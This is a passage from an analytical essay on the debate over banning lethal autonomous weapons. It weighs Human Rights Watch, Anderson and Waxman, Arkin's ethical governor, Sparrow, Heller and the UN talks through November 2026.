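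Human Rights Watch and the clinic did not give up the argument, and devoted a whole report to it in 2015, *Mind the Gap*.

The accountability gap is real, but part of it already exists when humans choose the targets. A pilot who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not a war criminal, and the victims' families get no trial. With an autonomous weapon, however, investigators may find that no one decided to attack those particular people, which leaves a court with no one whose knowledge and intentions it could examine. State responsibility partly fills the gap if the state pays compensation and corrects the weapon, but Anderson and Waxman did not explain what would make a powerful state do either.

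### Would safer wars be more common?

Anderson and Waxman thought the warning in "Losing Humanity" that robots would make wars easier to start was morally confused. They argued that refusing a technology that protects soldiers or civilians, in the hope that the danger to them will restrain politicians, treats those people as hostages.

They added that critics had raised the same objection to high-altitude bombing and remotely piloted drones. People generally think that armies should fight in the least harmful way available, and Anderson and Waxman saw no reason to reverse that principle for robots. Some uses of force are also desirable, such as stopping an atrocity, and safer weapons might make governments more willing to undertake them. They also thought that politics, diplomacy and the nature of the threat affect how often countries go to war much more than the choice of weapons does.

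The comparison with hostages is strongest for the attacker's own soldiers, whom a ban would keep in danger for the sake of a political effect. It is weaker for civilians in the country under attack, who may be safer in any given war but are worse off if there are more wars. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars more than twice as frequent, total civilian deaths would rise. Anderson and Waxman estimated neither effect. Their view that weapons have little effect on how often wars occur is plausible, but their argument depends on it and they gave no evidence for it.

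### Lasers, stigma and a different kind of treaty

Schmitt had already discounted the closest precedent for a preemptive ban, the 1995 treaty on blinding lasers. Its scope is another difficulty because, as Anderson and colleagues noted, it bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Negotiators could write that rule because a laser's purpose is largely settled when engineers design it, whereas an army can change a robot's autonomy later with new software or fewer operators.

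Blinding laser weapons are an example of a preemptive ban, but they also support the case for national reviews. According to Anderson and Waxman, who cited their own interviews, Defense Department lawyers reviewed the weapons in the 1990s and rejected them.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic expected the stigma of a treaty to restrain states that refused to join it. Anderson and Waxman expected shared standards to raise "the political and diplomatic costs" for adversaries who build or sell unlawful weapons. Both plans rely on states caring about their reputation, so neither will restrain Russia if reputation has no effect on it. A treaty gives critics a clearer text to cite, but informal standards might win over governments that would never sign a ban.

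The proposed treaty has also changed. In 2013 a British group called Article 36 argued that every lethal decision should be under "meaningful human control", and the phrase became a major theme of the UN meeting in May 2014. Human Rights Watch and the clinic adopted the standard and later moved from a plain ban towards a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

This meets one of the main objections, because a state could keep an autonomous missile defence and continue research that might protect civilians. Anderson and Waxman also changed their position slightly. By 2017 they wrote that the debate was really about how to regulate the interaction between machines and people, which a rule about human control would also regulate.

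But Anderson and colleagues had already objected that a minimum level of human control is no clearer a line than a maximum level of autonomy. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as vague, but a state can apply a vague standard to itself more easily than it can prove that another state has broken one. Anderson and Waxman also doubted regulatory treaties. They thought detailed rules would soon be out of date and general ones would give too little guidance, so they wanted informal standards to develop first. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether and how soon the rules should become binding.

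### The talks by December 2026

Anderson and Waxman predicted that states would be unable to agree on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This is more agreement than Anderson and Waxman led readers to expect, but it does not quite refute them. They had said that the category is easy to define in the abstract but that the definition would be hard to apply to particular weapons, and states have not yet agreed that any weapon covered by the definition is prohibited.

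Many states support action on autonomous weapons, but fewer have asked for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports support for the UN General Assembly's nonbinding 2026 resolution. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through November's review conference of the Convention on Conventional Weapons in Geneva.

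That conference was the best chance of starting treaty negotiations in 2026, the deadline UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set. He asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A few days before it opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

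They did not succeed. The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. Neither report gives China's position.

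Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Giving his personal view, Rauf said that the text avoids the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

So far Anderson and Waxman have been right that major military powers would resist a treaty. However, the result in Geneva makes the resistance look greater than it is, because the Convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Anderson and Waxman also predicted that full autonomy would remain rare for the foreseeable future. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts, but that armies have not yet deployed them widely.

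States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere. Rauf said the most committed states are increasingly willing to do so if the next two years produce little, and mentioned the Oslo Process, the talks outside the Convention that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty could include the prohibitions that Russia kept out of the Geneva text, but its effect on the United States, Russia and Israel would probably depend on stigma.

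## Arkin's argument that robots could spare more civilians than soldiers do

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that robots could one day follow the law of war better than soldiers do, and so kill fewer civilians. He had been working on the idea with US Army funding for several years before "Losing Humanity" came out. In his 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that robots only had to behave better than people in battle, and he did not expect them to be perfect.

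Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who cannot tell whether an approaching car carries a bomb may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. An army can program a robot to wait, risking only the machine. Robots also feel no fear or anger. They could carry radar that works through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin added that a robot working beside soldiers might record their crimes, which could deter some soldiers from committing them.

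Arkin wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, his reply to "Losing Humanity", that robots would reach the standard "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations. Examples in Arkin (2015) include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter such as the Korean demilitarised zone. He wanted armies to use the robots in wars between states, not against insurgents, and alongside soldiers rather than in place of them. That last condition weakens his first reason a little, since a robot that holds fire until its target is certain may endanger the soldiers next to it. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, he thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

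### What soldiers in Iraq told the US Army

Much of Arkin's evidence about how troops behave comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, meaning they had damaged property, or hit or kicked someone, when it was not necessary. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

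The last figure supports Arkin's point about emotion. But the survey measured attitudes and mostly lesser abuses, not how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, so it gives no error rate to compare robots against.

It also fits Arkin's argument poorly because the troops were fighting insurgents among civilians, a setting he rules out for the first robots. He thinks robots could work soonest where fewer civilians are present, so they would have fewer lives to save there.

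### How the ethical governor works

Arkin would make a robot obey the law with an ethical governor, a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor evaluates an attack only if the robot's sensors have identified the target with at least the level of certainty that people set before the mission.

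The governor then makes three checks, always in the same order:

1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions, taken from the law of war and the orders for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
2. It looks for an order that requires the attack. A lawful attack that nobody has called for does not go ahead.
3. It calculates proportionality. It tries different weapons and release points, estimates the harm from each, and looks for the combination that destroys the target with the least harm to civilians. If the remaining harm is too great for a target of that importance, it holds fire.

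In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reuse an example from the original work. An armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where commanders have authorised attacks. There is a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The attack passes the first check because the convoy is not a protected target, and the second because the drone has orders to engage convoys.

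In the original simulation, the convoy ranked low in importance, at two out of five, which allowed only a low level of civilian harm. The governor chose a guided bomb, which was 90 percent effective against a small convoy, over a missile that was 20 percent effective. It rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the apartment building until it found one that spared both. The drone then attacked, although anyone in the taxi might die. In a second test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked an attack at the first check because it treated the cemetery as cultural property.

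Arkin's team ran these tests entirely in simulation, using made-up weapon statistics and limits on civilian harm. The simulation also assumed that the drone had identified the convoy correctly. The tests therefore showed that a program can apply such rules in order once it has the facts, which few critics doubted, but they did not show whether a drone can get those facts.

Arkin called the work "baby-steps". His 2010 list of unsolved problems included telling combatants from civilians, turning legal texts into rules a machine can use, and making clear who is responsible for each mission. The newer work, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would score a weapon's readiness for a mission by simulating many variants of that mission. A score of zero means the proposed use is illegal, and a score of one means it meets the legal minimum. Arkin and his colleagues say parts of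 the system are still under development.

### Objections to the governor

"Losing Humanity" treated the governor as a serious attempt to make robots lawful but questioned, as it did with other software, whether anyone could program it for every situation. This doubt applies most to the third check, because someone has to decide in advance how much the convoy matters and how many deaths that justifies, as with Schmitt's programmed casualty ceilings.

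In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Sparrow (2016) also found problems with the earlier steps in Arkin's argument. A robot has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it can, carrying a rifle does not make someone a fighter, because men in parts of Afghanistan carry weapons as a matter of honour. Sparrow also thought Arkin treated ethics as a list of clear rules, when people need to understand what an action means before they can tell which rule applies.

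Arkin suggested that a human operator could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow answered that this gives up much of the speed and independence that armies want from autonomy. A robot that asks for help only in hard cases must also be able to recognise them, which takes the same judgement it lacks.

Sparrow thought the claim that robots could never tell military from civilian targets in any setting "simply looks false". There are few civilian submarines, and tanks look different from cars on radar and infrared. He still worried about enemies who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, because a crippled warship may give off the same signals as a working one. Sparrow's view is close to Arkin's position on narrow missions, and they disagree mainly about whether success in those missions would be enough.

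### A moratorium or a ban?

Arkin supported UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns's call for a moratorium. He wanted governments to hold back the weapons until research showed whether they could meet international standards, and said he could accept a ban if they could not. A moratorium would let the research continue, unlike the permanent ban that Human Rights Watch wanted. Anderson and Waxman also thought it important to continue the research.

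Arkin also thought Human Rights Watch was contradicting itself. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the group had argued that armies had a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities because these weapons endanger fewer civilians. If robots endangered even fewer, Arkin argued, armies would have the same duty to use them.

The comparison with guided bombs works only if robots do turn out to spare more civilians than soldiers do. By 2003 armies had used guided bombs in several wars, whereas Arkin's robot was a simulation. Someone could therefore consistently recommend guided bombs, which had a combat record, and oppose autonomous robots, which had none. But a treaty against developing such robots might prevent them from ever acquiring one.

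Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security blog *Lawfare*, similarly asked in late 2012 whether Human Rights Watch preferred indiscriminate humans to discriminating robots. Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, defended the organisation's position on the blog. Stephen Goose, who directed its arms division, argued for a ban in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in December 2015, and Arkin wrote the reply.

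By the time Arkin wrote that reply, the two sides were closer than their slogans suggested. He supported a moratorium on "development and deployment" and proposed that people be able to override the robots while they operate. He still wanted research to continue, and the moratorium to end if the research succeeded.

Arkin also described a cruise missile that could call off its own strike, and software that advises soldiers on the ethics of an attack. Neither has to pick its own targets. If a person chooses the target and the missile can only call off the strike, it might save the civilians Arkin is worried about without being an autonomous weapon. This possibility weakens his case against a ban, at least for targets that a person can choose in advance.

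### Fear, anger and compassion

Human Rights Watch accepted in 2014 that robots would not act out of fear or anger. But it repeated the point from "Losing Humanity" that they would also lack compassion, which can restrain soldiers even when they serve a dictator.

Arkin's sources partly support this. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80 percent could have. Historians have questioned the figures. If they are roughly right, many people are reluctant to kill. But the study was about shooting at armed enemies, so it is weak evidence of how soldiers treat civilians. The Iraq survey suggests that anger can overcome whatever restraint soldiers feel.

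Both effects can be real, but they matter in different armies. Replacing frightened soldiers with robots may save civilians when an army wants to obey the law. If its leaders want to kill civilians, however, the soldiers' reluctance may be the last protection those civilians have. The governor would not help them, because the same leaders would control its list of prohibitions.

Human Rights Watch also pointed out that police could use these weapons. Outside war, officers may kill only as a last resort to protect life, and they often avoid killing by talking to the person. A robot is unlikely to persuade anyone, and people may not know how to behave in front of one. Arkin makes his case for robots in war, so he does not answer this objection.

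### Do machines make fewer mistakes?

Schmitt used two mistaken shootdowns by American forces to show that human judgement can be less reliable than instruments. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew came to believe it was descending to attack. Arkin attributes the mistake partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people.

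These cases show that people make terrible mistakes even with good information, but not that a machine acting alone would have made fewer. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, mentions that an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003 after a system malfunction. A few disasters on each side cannot establish whether people or machines make more errors.

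Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, has argued since 2023 that machines will eventually do better than soldiers. In 2024, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to him jointly, and Marta Bo replied separately. Heller closed the exchange in May 2025 with *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. His standard, which is close to Arkin's, is that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can prove that the weapon would obey the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He thought machines might meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

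Arkin's critics doubted the machines' training. Schwarz and Renic said that developers build and test these systems on limited and sometimes artificial data. Bo said that a system's accuracy in a test may not hold in a war that differs from the test. Heller answered that soldiers have the same problem, only worse, because no exercise can make them truly afraid of dying, while a machine can practise far more situations without getting tired. His point about fear is fair, but a real war differs from an exercise in other ways too. An enemy who learns how the machine recognises targets can set out to fool it, and more practice on the old situations might not help.

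Heller also argued, much as Wood later did, that the law mostly relies on signs a machine can detect. He conceded that some cases need human judgement and gave the example of two boys with toy guns, which is nearly the same as the one in "Losing Humanity".

Bo added that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller pointed to psychological experiments, records of how accurately soldiers shoot, and figures on misidentification in Iraq and Afghanistan. These are useful, but none compares soldiers with an autonomous weapon on the same task. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that convincing evidence was hard to gather because the weapons mostly did not exist. In 2025 Heller still called the superiority of machines a "prediction".

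Neither Arkin nor Heller has produced a sound comparison. A sound one would give soldiers and machines the same missions, rules and intelligence, then count the civilians harmed and the real targets missed. Even that might not predict the total harm, because a system that makes fewer mistakes per target can still kill more civilians if it lets an army attack many more targets. Bo was worried about the speed at which AI can nominate targets, and gave Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems as examples of software that generates targets for people to approve.

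Bo also thought that comparing humans with machines ignores the fact that armies mostly use AI in teams with humans. People in such teams tend to trust the machine too much. Heller replied that they can also trust it too little, and that we want humans in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapon. The second point is reasonable once someone has measured how far the weapon can be trusted, but armies have to decide whether to keep humans in the loop before they have that measurement.

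### Would better performance settle the matter?

Anderson and Waxman thought attackers should be judged morally by how well they behave, whether they are people or machines. They saw no deeper principle that would require a human to do the killing if machines reliably killed fewer civilians.

Sparrow thought the record of human soldiers was the wrong standard for judging robots. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by saying other soldiers kill three. We require soldiers never to kill civilians through negligence, even though we know some will. In his view, sending a machine into battle while expecting it to break the rules is defensible only if only the number of deaths matters.

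Sparrow's standard is higher than the one armies apply to their other weapons. Commanders use guided bombs knowing that some will miss. If that is acceptable, Sparrow needs to explain why a robot's mistakes are more like a soldier's negligence than a bomb's malfunction. Perhaps they are if the robot chose the victim, but then his objection depends on who makes the choice rather than on error rates.

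Some defenders of the weapons cite the preferences of the people at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow answers that these people had to choose between two threats and had agreed to neither. He seems right about consent, but their preference is still a good reason to choose the less destructive form of attack if one is coming anyway.

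The clinic's dignity objection, that a machine cannot understand what a death means, applies however well the machine performs. Human Rights Watch made this objection in *Shaking the Foundations* in 2014 and returned to the subject in *A Hazard to Human Rights* in 2025. The 2014 report quoted Heyns, who said that no level of technical competence can justify using the weapons if they are morally unacceptable.

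Sparrow tried to work out what this objection rests on. He started from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat the enemy as a person, and that whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at that person. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have considered the person who dies. But Sparrow noted that if the robot is only a tool, the commander who launches it is doing the killing, much like an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. In that case, the commander can respect the enemy if the officer can.

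He therefore argued from convention instead. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because people understand it as showing contempt. He thought that most people see killing by robot the same way, as treating human beings "like vermin", and that this is enough to justify a treaty. He admitted that this case is weaker than opponents of the weapons might like.

An argument from convention depends on what people think, which Arkin had tried to measure. For *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin surveyed 430 people online in 2007, asking them to assume that the robots followed the same laws as soldiers. Averaged over six military roles, 85 percent accepted human soldiers, 73 percent accepted robots under a soldier's control and 51 percent accepted autonomous robots. "Losing Humanity" cited this survey as evidence of public unease. But the respondents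 had volunteered, and more than half had experience in robotics research, so the figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. Acceptance of autonomous robots also depended on the role. It was 85 percent for reconnaissance and 30 percent for crowd control. People seem to be uneasy about giving robots power over civilians, but this unease is much less settled than the revulsion at mutilating the dead.

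Horowitz reported the blunter reply that the dignity argument may romanticise war. Nearly 60,000 British soldiers were killed or wounded on the first day of the Somme, and it is hard to say that people killed by shellfire died with more dignity than someone shot by a machine. This shows that wars already violate dignity on a huge scale, but it is a weak reason to add another way of doing so.

The harder problem for Sparrow is that his argument is mainly about the respect we owe enemy soldiers, but if Arkin is right, more civilians would die under a ban. Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic, whom Heller quotes, answer that it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life. Heller says he would join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines could not outperform soldiers, whereas for those who share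 Heyns's view, no test result could justify the weapons.
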